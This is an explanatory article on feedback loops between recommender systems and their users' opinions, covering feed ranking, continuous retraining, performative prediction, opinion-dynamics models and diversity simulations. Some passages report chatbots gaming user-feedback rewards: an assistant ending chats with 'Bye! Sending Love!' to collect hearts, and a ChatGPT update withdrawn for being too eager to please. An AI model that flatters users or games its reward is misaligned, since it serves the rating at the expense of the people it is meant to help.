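# Feedback loops between recommendation systems and the opinions of their users

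## How a system learns from the people it influences

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social feed, videos on a streaming site or products in a shop. Most large recommenders use records of what people did with earlier items, including clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Engineers call this behaviour engagement and treat it as a sign of interest. Similarly, developers train chatbots partly on the ratings and reactions of people who read the chatbots' answers.

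Someone who has read a recommender's selections for a year may click differently than when they signed up, and may think differently too. Engineers will then fit the next version of the system to the later clicks. This cycle, in which a system's outputs change people and their changed behaviour or judgements become its new data, is a feedback loop. It makes improvements hard to measure. When users rate a new version above the old one, the developers may have improved the system, the users' preferences may have shifted towards what it recommends, or both.

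Public debate about such loops goes back to about 2010, when the internet activist Eli Pariser coined the phrase "filter bubble". In a book of that name the following year, he warned that search engines and feeds that select content based on past clicks would show people more and more of what they already believed and cut them off from everything else. The phrase combines a claim about what people see with a claim about what they come to believe, and the evidence for the two can differ.

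### One post on its way through a recommender

X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed with a description of each stage, so readers can trace a single post through the system. Suppose a user opens the app while her town is arguing about a new cycle lane. The day's posts include a short video in favour of the lane, from an account she does not follow.

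Scoring every post on the platform for her would take too long, so the system first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts by accounts she follows. The rest come from a search of the whole platform. One neural network turns her engagement history into a list of numbers (an embedding), another does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers are closest to hers. According to *Phoenix*, the documentation of X's ranking model, this search cuts millions of posts to hundreds or thousands. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked.

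The ranking model now predicts, for each remaining post, the probability that she will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author, report it, and so on. A weighted sum turns these predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. For example, take invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report. If the cycle-lane video has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, it scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. A holiday photo with an 8% chance of a like and no chance of a reply or report scores 0.08. The video ranks higher, although she is less likely to like it, because people argue underneath it. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the system shows her the highest-scoring posts.

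Other platforms use similar logic, though the details differ. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the prediction step to one idea, that a person will probably respond to a post as similar people responded to similar posts. These predictions are usually poor for any one person. Narayanan estimates that on most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. The volume of data makes up for this, since a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

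Suppose she watches the video to the end and replies. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens to such a response in a recommender built by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. One data stream carries users' actions, and another carries the information about user and item that the model used to make its prediction. A program matches the two and combines them into a training example, in effect "given this user and this item, the user clicked". The model is retrained on these examples, meaning that it is fitted again on data gathered since its deployment. This retraining runs continuously and sends updated parameters to the live system every few minutes. X also trains its production model continuously, according to *Phoenix*.

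Her reply therefore affects her later recommendations in two ways. It joins her engagement history, so her next feed can change even if the model's parameters do not. It also enters the training data, where it slightly changes the model's predictions, including those for people who resemble her and have never seen the video.

Liu and colleagues say they update their model frequently because users' interests change, sometimes within minutes, and a model fitted to last month's behaviour becomes outdated. Their design tracks the latest behaviour but cannot distinguish interests that arose in the user's own life from those the feed brought about.

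### The same cycle in a chatbot

A chatbot writes its output, while a recommender selects it, but both get feedback from people's responses in much the same way. Chatbots learn from these responses mainly through two training methods. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Its predictions can then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so nobody has to read each of the millions of answers that training produces.

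The ratings used to train chatbots traditionally came from paid annotators following written guidelines, so changes in users' opinions did not affect the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced part of that signal with reactions from users of Meta's assistant, who can press on an answer and attach a heart. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers used a million labelled examples to train a reward model to predict hearts, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar addition, a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It was part of an update that the company withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please.

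Many systems learn from both annotators' judgments and users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, supplemented by predictions of user behaviour, such as whether the user would continue the conversation. Users also shaped the training indirectly, because many of the conversations that annotators judged and many of the prompts used to train the model came from recent user traffic.

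*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a programming assistant whose makers turn users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. A system can also learn from users without asking for ratings, because people post a chatbot's better answers online and developers later collect web text to train the next model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that GPT-3.5 learned from web data that included texts users had made with GPT-3 and chosen to share. Users' choices about which texts to share acted as an implicit reward.

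### The two halves of the loop

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the technical literature, presents the loop as a circle from user to data to model and back to user. For the question of opinions, it helps to divide the circle into influence, where the system changes the person, and learning, where the person's data changes the system.

There is little dispute that recommendation systems learn from their users, since companies build them to do so and publish the engineering. It is much harder to establish that the systems influence their users, because that requires measuring people, and company logs are poorly suited to this. Chen and colleagues stress that these logs are observational and record responses only to what the system showed, so they mix users' tastes with the system's earlier choices. A missing click may mean that the user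 disliked the item or was never shown it.

Establishing a feedback loop requires evidence both that recommendations change users' opinions and that those changes affect later recommendations. An experiment might show that a feed changed people's views on the cycle lane over six weeks, but it would not show whether the new views changed what anyone clicked, whether those clicks changed the retrained model, or whether the new model pushed further in the same direction. Similarly, a company's proof that it retrains its model every few minutes would not show that users' opinions had changed. Even a complete loop need not amplify anything. If readers tire of a subject and click on it less, the next model shows them less of it and its influence fades. Researchers use formal models to work out when this happens and when the effects accumulate instead. Writing in 2023 for the Knight First Amendment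 Institute, Narayanan judged that researchers were not close to fully observing and explaining these loops, partly because their methods were immature and partly because platforms gave them too little access.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the newspaper in the town with the cycle-lane dispute has an app with its own recommender. The app estimates each reader's interest in articles that favour the lane, and between January and June the average estimate climbs from 40 to 50 on a scale of 100. There are at least four possible explanations for this rise.

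Some readers may have opposed the lane in January and come to support it by June. This is an opinion shift, a change in what a person believes or favours.

The readers may instead have changed only their behaviour. In spring the app moved the lane articles to the top of the screen, where people tap more. Some opponents also open them to leave angry comments. If asked how they would vote on the lane, these readers would all give the same answer as in January.

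A third possibility is that the mix of people using the app has changed. Suppose 500 of 1,000 readers supported the lane in January, and 200 opponents, annoyed by the coverage, have since deleted the app. Supporters now make up 500 of 800 readers, or 62.5%, though nobody has changed their mind. The app may well have caused this composition shift by driving opponents away.

Finally, the change may lie only in how the system represents its users. A retrained model has learned that readers of the gardening column often tap on lane articles, so it raises its estimate for every reader of the column, including hundreds who have never opened a lane article. The readers' views and taps have not changed, but they may later, because these readers will now see more lane articles in their feeds.

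Separating these cases takes more information than the average estimate. Asking the same readers the same question in both months would reveal a shift in opinion. Counting only readers who stayed throughout removes the effect of arrivals and departures, and running January's model on June's taps shows how much of the rise came from retraining. The first check needs a record of stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked, and platforms often lack one. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) uses six months of logs from a news app that had such a record, because its users had picked their own favourite categories and sources. But the app stored only each user's current choices, so a researcher could compare what users said with what they read but could not trace how their stated choices had changed.

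Experiments on chatbots also often measure only behaviour. When Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts more weight in training, users left more hearts. With too much weight, the model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts whether or not the conversation helped the user. The researchers did not ask users what they believed before and after the test.

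### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the newspaper does run a survey, and support for the lane among the same readers has risen from 40% to 48%. The app may not have caused the whole rise, because a lorry killed a cyclist in March and the council halved its estimate of the cost in April. Perhaps support would have reached 46% without the app, which would make the app's effect two points. If support had instead stayed at 40% when it would otherwise have risen to 46%, the app would have held it down by six points, even though the survey showed no change.

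That 46% is the unaffected baseline, the opinions the same population would have held if the system had not been deployed. A survey from January does not measure it, because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Researchers cannot observe the baseline directly, because the town cannot both have the app and not have it, so they have to estimate it, using methods of varying strength. Changes in engagement can also have causes other than the system. Nie and colleagues charted a clear rise in engagement over their chatbot's public versions and added that the growth was "not entirely attributable to model updates".

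The standard way to separate a system's effect from other influences is random assignment. Researchers randomly choose who receives the system, or a new version of it, and who does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, and both will hear the same news. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the system.

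A test measures an effect relative to what the comparison group received. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to a new chatbot model and 10% to the current one, and compared the two for a week. Seven of the eight models they tested after launch raised engagement. These tests are sound comparisons of one chatbot with another, but they have no unaffected baseline because the comparison group was also talking to a chatbot. A week is also a short time for a change of opinion to build up.

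Researchers report the size of an effect in several ways that are easy to confuse. A rise in support from 46% to 48% is an increase of two percentage points, or about 4% in relative terms. Relative figures can make small changes in rare events look large. Han and colleagues reported 28% more hearts from their most strongly optimised model. If the starting rate was near the one in a thousand they give for the assistant as a whole, that is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

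When people answer on a scale, such as rating their warmth towards a political party from 0 to 100, researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers spread within a group. If the SD is 25 and the system moves the average by 2.5 points, the effect is 0.1 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 54% of it. This lets researchers compare studies that use different questionnaires, but the same 2.5 points would count as 0.25 SD in a group whose answers had an SD of 10.

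## Mathematical models of users and recommenders that change each other

A mathematical model of a feedback loop combines a rule for how people respond to a system with a rule for how the system learns from their responses. Several of the best-known models are simple enough to solve by hand.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Standard machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't change the population. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. It calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for instance, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

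In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people generate once a developer deploys that model. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and retraining picks the model that does best on the latest data:

next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A performatively stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged. The model is the best fit to the population it has produced, so its developers see no reason to replace it.

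Take the newspaper app from the town with the cycle-lane dispute, and suppose that its model is a single number, the predicted share of readers who support the lane. The higher the prediction, the more favourable articles the app shows, and readers respond so that

actual support = 0.2 + 0.5 × predicted support

The app starts with a prediction of 0 and measures support of 0.2. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.2, the app shows more favourable articles, and support rises to 0.3. Further rounds give predictions of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, each halving the remaining distance to 0.4. The predictions approach 0.4 because retraining would leave a prediction of 0.4 unchanged (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4).

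The app now predicts that 40% of readers support the lane, and 40% do, so its prediction error is zero. But 20% would support the lane without the app's influence, so the app caused half of the support it correctly predicts. No test of its accuracy on current readers would reveal this.

The 20% baseline depends on the extra assumption that having no app affects readers in the same way as having an app that predicts zero. As *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, Perdomo and colleagues define the data only for deployed models. Their framework has no term for a population without a model, and therefore none for the effect of deploying one.

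Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does under a condition on three quantities, which they write as ε, γ and β. Since other models use those letters differently, call them s, m and L:

- The sensitivity s is the furthest that the data can move when the model changes by one unit.
- The curvature m is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum.
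- The smoothness L is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.

If s × L / m is less than 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most s × L / m. For squared error, L and m both equal 2. In the newspaper example, s is 0.5, which is why the distance halves every time.

If people's responses change abruptly at some prediction, the process may never settle. Suppose that a prediction below one half alarms the lane's supporters so much that everyone comes to support it, while a prediction of one half or more makes them complacent and nobody does. The prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give this example in abstract form, but real responses can also change abruptly. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating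 falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to data from Wisconsin in which the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo proved that developers can still reach a kind of stability, however people respond, if they choose at random among several models. In the cycle-lane example, the app would randomly pick a prediction just below or just above one half each time. Support would average 50% over many rounds, and no single prediction would fit the combined data noticeably better. Readers' opinions would still swing from one extreme to the other, so a stable set of models does not imply stable opinions.

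A stable model also need not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative optimum as the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the population it would produce. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If, for illustration, it lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.1 × (prediction − 0.5), the stable prediction is about 0.722, which matches the coin's actual probability of heads. The optimum is 0.75. The coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

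If readers follow the linear rule, the newspaper's developers could work out the 20% from their own records. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses rules of this form, where an outcome is a fixed part plus a multiple of the prediction, and shows that two successive retrainings are enough to separate the two parts. The app's predictions went from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.35. The second step is half the size of the first, so the multiple is 0.5 and the fixed part is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

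The method gives wrong results if something else changes at the same time. Suppose the council halves its estimate of the lane's cost just before the last of these retrainings, raising the fixed part to 0.25. The last prediction is then 0.40 instead of 0.35, which makes the two steps equal, so the same calculation gives incorrect values for both the multiple (1) and the fixed part (0.1).

When influence is so strong that the multiple is above 1, each round adds more than the last and the predictions grow without limit. Hardt also shows that a large enough penalty on big predictions during training (a form of regularization) makes them converge, but to values below the actual outcomes.

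### One reader and one recommender

Performative prediction describes a population's data without following anyone's opinion from one article to the next. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a single user who reads about a single issue on a news site. Her opinion lies between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly in favour). At each step the recommender shows her one article, which counts as either −1 or +1, and her opinion changes as follows:

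new opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article's position

The three weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. α is the weight of the user's initial opinion, β is the weight of her current opinion, and γ is the weight of the article. Seeing the headline is enough to update her opinion.

Whether she clicks depends on how well the article matches her opinion:

probability of a click = ½ + ½ × current opinion × article's position

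In the model by Rossi and colleagues, a user with an opinion of +0.3 clicks on 65% of favourable articles and 35% of hostile ones. The recommender has no data on her opinion, but it records the share of each side's articles that she has clicked. It shows an article from the side with the higher click rate with probability 1 − ε, and one from the other side with probability ε. The exploration rate, ε, lets the recommender keep testing the side she clicks on less. The feed is random at ε = 0.5, and most of their simulations use 0.05.

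To isolate the effect of the feed, Rossi and colleagues assume that headlines shift a user's opinion whether or not she agrees with them. Her preference for articles she agrees with therefore affects her opinion only through what the recommender learns from her clicks.

Suppose that the recommender has settled on favourable articles. They make up a share 1 − ε of the feed and hostile ones a share ε, so the average position is 1 − 2ε. In the long run the user's average opinion stops changing. Setting the new opinion equal to the current one, and using the fact that 1 − β = α + γ, gives

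long-run opinion = [α × initial opinion + γ × (1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

For a user whom the recommender steers to the hostile side, the plus sign becomes a minus. Subtracting one result from the other gives the gap between two users who started with the same opinion:

gap = 2γ/(α + γ) × (1 − 2ε)

The initial opinion cancels out, and so does β, which affects how quickly opinions move but not where they end up. The remaining expression is the pull of the articles relative to that of the initial opinion, multiplied by how one-sided the feed is.

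In one of the paper's simulations, α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15, ε = 0.05 and the initial opinion is 0.30. The formula then gives an opinion of +0.60 for a user steered towards favourable articles and −0.30 for one steered towards hostile articles, a gap of 0.9 on a scale 2 wide. The recommender begins by showing one article from each side. If a user happens to click only the hostile one, she is then shown mostly hostile articles, and her opinion starts to move in that direction. Chance can decide the outcome only if the initial opinion is no further from zero than (γ/α) × (1 − 2ε), which is 0.9 here.

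Rossi and colleagues measure the recommender's effect by comparing it with a random feed, which would leave this user at 0.15. Relative to that baseline, personalisation moves her by 0.45 in one direction or the other. But a random feed also changes opinions, because a balanced stream of articles pulls everyone towards the middle. She would presumably have stayed at 0.30 if she had read nothing, and relative to that baseline, personalisation moves her either 0.30 upwards or 0.60 downwards.

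Averages over many users can hide the effect. If everyone starts at zero, about half end up near +0.45 and half near −0.45, so a survey that reported only the mean would show no change.

Steering raises the click rate of the user at +0.60 to 77%, compared with 50% in a random feed. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 narrows the gap from 0.9 to 0.5 but cuts her click rate to 60%. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, found that exploration plays a similar role in a recommender designed as if its users' tastes never change. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns those tastes correctly while changing them, but it can polarize its users if it explores too little.

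### When interests run to extremes

In the model of Rossi and colleagues, the weight α keeps pulling the user back towards her initial opinion. Without it, she would end up near +0.9 or −0.9 at an exploration rate of 0.05, whatever she first believed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied interests with no such pull and no upper limit in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In weak degeneracy, it keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between. In strong degeneracy, it eventually goes beyond any given distance from its starting point and stays there.

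Their simplest rule is

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + a constant

If exposure strengthens an interest, as with k = 0.1 and a constant of zero, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 100 after 49 steps. If exposure weakens it, as with k = −0.1, the interest shrinks toward zero.

Real interests also change by chance, and Jiang and colleagues proved results for that case too. Weak degeneracy follows if there is some threshold above which the interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Even an interest that fell on most days and rose on a few could meet this condition. Strong degeneracy has stricter conditions. Single steps must have a maximum size, and once the interest is extreme enough, it must on average move further out by at least some fixed amount each time, which would not happen if users grew bored with familiar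 subjects.

Both results concern an item that the recommender keeps showing forever. To study how the recommender chooses items, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each step. Clicking on an item changed her interest in it one way and not clicking changed it the other way, by an amount that varied between items. Every recommender that chose items by their expected appeal soon narrowed the feed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. A recommender that chose at random also changed her interests, but much more slowly.

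More accurate recommenders generally made users' interests drift faster, since a recommender that knows what a user likes can reinforce it efficiently. But adding a little random noise to a recommender with perfect knowledge of a user's interests also sped up the drift, because the noise led it to items whose appeal could grow even faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The best remedies were to keep exploring and to keep adding new items, so that no single item returned too often.

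Jiang and colleagues treated items as unrelated, so a click on one video doesn't affect the recommender's predictions about similar ones. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook (2021) analysed a more realistic design, matrix factorization, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. It shows items with higher scores more often. The items' lists stay fixed, while the user's list changes with her reactions.

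The researchers assumed that users' opinions drift, so that a user's true chance of liking an item is a little higher than the system predicts if the item's score is positive, and a little lower if it is negative. For example, a score of 0.5 gives a prediction of 62%, but the true chance is 69% for the least impressionable users in their simulations. The system therefore receives more likes than predicted and raises the score. By the time it predicts 69%, the true chance has reached 75%, so the prediction is always too low.

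Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items differ enough from one another, this process has only one resting point, a list of zeros, which describes a user with no preferences. For any other user, the numbers in the list move further from zero overall with every update. In simulations, the predictions moved towards certainty that the user would like or dislike an item. The proof does not show how fast this happens, and the assumed drift weakens as preferences become strong.

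The assumption about drift already contains much of this result. The model defines a user's true taste as the system's current prediction plus a push in the same direction, so she has no taste of her own to return to. If she had one, like the initial opinion in Rossi and colleagues' model, the proof would no longer apply.

The paper also reports an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, covering users whose recommendations over a week had contained more than 25% borderline nudity. Facebook cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a comparison group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos than the second, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This seems to conflict with the trade-off in Rossi and colleagues' model, where a recommender that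 influences users less earns fewer clicks. But the experiment recorded views and engagement, so it does not establish whether users' tastes had drifted beforehand or returned afterwards.

### Users who notice the influence

In the models described so far, users accept whatever the recommender does to them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who can resist. Its update rule resembles that of Rossi and colleagues, except that an article affects only users who click on it. When a user ignores a recommendation, her opinion moves back towards where it started.

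In their main example, α is 0.25 and β is 0.2, which leaves a weight of 0.55 for the article. A user who is firmly against some proposal (−1) keeps receiving articles in favour of it (+1). If she always clicks, her opinion settles at +0.375, so she ends up supporting the proposal.

She could instead give up the platform gradually by clicking on all of the first eight recommendations, four of the next eight, then two, one and finally none. Her opinion returns to −1, but she no longer benefits from the service.

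Under a third policy, she cuts back only as far as necessary. At the end of each block she compares her opinion with her initial one, and if it has moved by more than 0.1, she clicks on three fewer articles in the next block. She goes from eight articles per block to five to two, and then stops cutting because her opinion now ends each block within about 0.01 of −1.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score these policies by weighing the benefit of reading against the distance from the user's initial opinion. If every click is worth 1 and the user cares equally about reading and staying close to that opinion, always clicking scores about −0.19, quitting scores 0 and cutting back scores about 0.12. Users who care mostly about reading do better by always clicking.

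However, the score counts only her final opinion. With these weights, the user who reads two articles per block goes from −0.99 to +0.10 after the first and +0.32 after the second, then drifts back during the six she ignores. Few people go from firm opposition to mild support after two articles and back again within the next six. She must also remember what she originally thought and notice that she has moved, which may be hard when the change is gradual. The mathematical results cover only a platform that repeats the same recommendation whatever she does.

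### Where the update rules come from

These models prove that certain loops are possible. A recommender can predict its users perfectly and still have changed their opinions, and two people with the same opinion can end up on opposite sides because of a few early clicks. Whether this happens in a model depends on how strongly people respond, whether anything draws them back, and how much the recommender explores. The models do not show how often real users meet these conditions, because researchers have seldom fitted the update rules to real people.

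According to Lankireddy and colleagues, most modellers borrow a rule from psychology or from research on how people influence one another, and some estimate one from data. Rossi and colleagues defend their linear rule by citing experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after a discussion. These experiments support the direction of the effect but do not provide values for α and γ. Kalimeris and colleagues chose their drift function for its plausible shape. Jiang and colleagues say a main limitation is that nobody can observe a user's interests directly, so testing their theory would require a good substitute measure.

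The click rule matters just as much. Rossi and colleagues assume that people click on what they agree with. In the cycle-lane town, some opponents open favourable articles to leave angry comments. A recommender that learned from those clicks would send these readers more favourable articles, and under the same update rule the loop would pull their opinions towards the middle instead of the extreme.

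More realistic models need more of these unmeasured weights. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds friends who influence one another and creators who adapt their posts to their audience. In this model, opinions form more distinct clusters when recommendations have more influence on users, but the strength of that influence is again an input.

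According to the formula, the gap depends heavily on such inputs. When α and γ are both 0.15, two users with the same initial opinion can end up 0.9 apart. With the same recommender, but with α at 0.29 and γ at 0.01, they end up 0.06 apart, a difference that a survey could easily miss. To tell which case is closer to reality, researchers would have to measure how far a recommendation moves people's opinions and how much of that movement remains after the recommendations stop.

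## Simulations of repeated retraining

The proofs about retraining apply only to recommenders and users simple enough to describe in a line or two of algebra. A shop with a thousand customers and a neural network that learns from each month's sales is too complex for them, so researchers often simulate the loop with artificial customers who choose items by a rule. They can then rerun the same period without recommendations, which no company can do with its real customers.

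### Building a simulated platform

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates repeated retraining of recommenders for online shopping and music streaming. The first version of each recommender learns from real records, called seed data. The shopping records are Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 that American customers volunteered, and the music records are Last.fm listening histories from 2006 to 2008. After the researchers removed people who were rarely active, the shopping data covered 1,021 customers and 1,448 kinds of product, and the music data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists.

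The study uses the first six months of records to train and test the recommender, then simulates the users. On each simulated day, the same people shop as in the real data and buy the same number of items, but the simulation decides which items. The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks an item from the recommender's list of 20 when making a purchase, with higher-scored items more likely to be picked. At an adoption rate of 0.2, one purchase in five comes from the list on average, and the user chooses the rest by her own choice rule.

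That rule begins with the items that might occur to her: 40% are bestsellers, 40% are things she has often bought before, and 20% are random items that are new to her. Each gets a utility, and items with higher utility are more likely to be chosen. Leaving out a term that is the same for every item,

utility = G × log(1 + total sales of the item) + λ / (1 + total sales of the item) + random noise

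Here G measures how unevenly the user has spread her past purchases, and λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items. A user whose purchases are more concentrated therefore favors popular items more strongly.

At the end of each of 24 simulated months, the researchers retrain the recommender on the purchases so far, update the sales figures in the choice rule, and measure how varied people's purchases are. They test eight recommenders, each at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The run at 0 is the baseline, since nobody in it takes a recommendation.

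### Individual and collective diversity

Barlacchi and colleagues measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all quantities are equal and approaches 1 when one accounts for nearly all of the total. The individual Gini compares the items one person bought, and the collective Gini compares the total sales of all items. In both cases, a higher number means less diversity.

Individual and collective Gini can move in opposite directions. Suppose Ann buys tea nine times, Ben buys rice nine times, Cara buys soap nine times, and each buys coffee once. Each has an individual Gini of 0.4, and the collective Gini across the four products is 0.15. A recommender then leads each of them to replace four purchases of their favourite with coffee. Each person's purchases are now split evenly between two products, so the individual Gini falls to 0. But coffee makes up half of all sales, and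 the collective Gini rises to 0.25. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

On the Amazon data, collective diversity generally fell as adoption rose. With SpectralCF, a recommender that treats purchases as a network linking users to items, the collective Gini after 24 months was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they took all of them. As the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, sales of coffee, the most popular product, grew by 36%, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Individual diversity changed slightly.

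On Last.fm, by contrast, individual diversity rose sharply with adoption for every recommender, while collective diversity changed little. ItemKNN, which suggests items that often occur together with a user's earlier choices, produced the largest gains at both levels. With SpectralCF, listeners mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew. This registers as a gain in individual diversity because the individual Gini measures how evenly plays are spread, not how many artists they cover. Someone who buys two products five times each has a Gini of 0, while someone who buys ten products, one of them eleven times and the others once, has a Gini of 0.45.

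*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the simulation, with more Amazon shoppers and a partly different set of recommenders. In that version, full adoption lowered the individual Gini by between 11% and 35%. With LightGCN, it also reduced collective diversity by 28%, because this recommender ended up recommending only the 20 bestsellers. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, left collective diversity about the same as without recommendations.

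### Following the same users for two years

The 2025 paper concluded that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy. In 2026 Barlacchi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by holding the adoption rate fixed and tracking the measures monthly. The average individual Gini rose throughout, in both datasets and at all adoption rates. Users who relied more on recommendations started with more even habits, but their diversity then declined much like everyone else's. The researchers therefore call the gain in individual diversity illusory.

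Their results do not quite support that word. Simulated users narrow their habits even at an adoption rate of 0, when the recommender has no influence on them. The recommender's effect is the gap between that run and the others in the same month. By that measure, heavy users of recommendations on Last.fm still had more even habits after two years. Comparing the first month with the last, like comparing the newspaper's January and June surveys, includes changes that would have happened anyway.

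At an adoption rate of 0, the decline can only come from the choice rule or from the measure. Two-fifths of the items a user considers are her own past favourites, and the rule gives more weight to bestsellers as her purchases become more concentrated. Repeat purchases also accumulate as the record gets longer. At full adoption nobody uses the choice rule, so the decline must have another source, such as a recommender that keeps recommending the same items.

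On the Amazon data, users' purchases also grew more alike over the two years, and more so at higher adoption rates. Both this similarity and the concentration of sales rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as if approaching a limit. On Last.fm, the similarity between listeners hardly changed.

### Homogenization

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) ran an influential early simulation of homogenization, the growing similarity between users, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each item had a fixed value to each user, who knew nearly all of that value in advance and weighed it against the item's position in the recommender's list. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one based on every user's true tastes.

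The researchers measured homogenization by pairing each user with the person whose profile in the recommender was most similar. They divided the number of items that both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people each chose ten items and five were the same, their overlap would be 5/15, or one third. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the ideal recommender produced.

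When each recommender was trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When the recommenders were retrained in every round, overlap kept growing for all except the random one, with no matching gain in value for users. Users who did worse under a recommender tended to overlap more with their partners.

This result depends heavily on how the pairs are formed. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's estimates, a difference of one line of code out of hundreds. With those pairs, two of the recommenders made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. A likely reason is that a recommender infers similarity largely from shared choices, so pairing users by its estimates matches people whose choices already overlap.

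Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separated two quantities that such measures can conflate: how much users differ from one another, and how varied each user's own choices are. In their simulation, recommenders based on past behaviour mainly reduced the differences between users and barely affected the variety within each user's choices. They define the strength of a filter bubble as the difference between users divided by the variety within each user's choices, so by their definition the bubbles weakened even though hardly anyone's choices had become broader.

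### Popularity bias

Recommenders tend to favour items that are already popular, and retraining can strengthen this popularity bias. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million ratings of films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender and simulated users picking films from its recommendations, with films near the top of a list more likely to be picked. They generated a rating for each chosen film and added it to the user's record. The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds for all three recommenders they tested.

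Over time, the mix of genres in women's records moved towards that of the whole original population, in which men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings. Women's records also moved further from their starting point than men's did.

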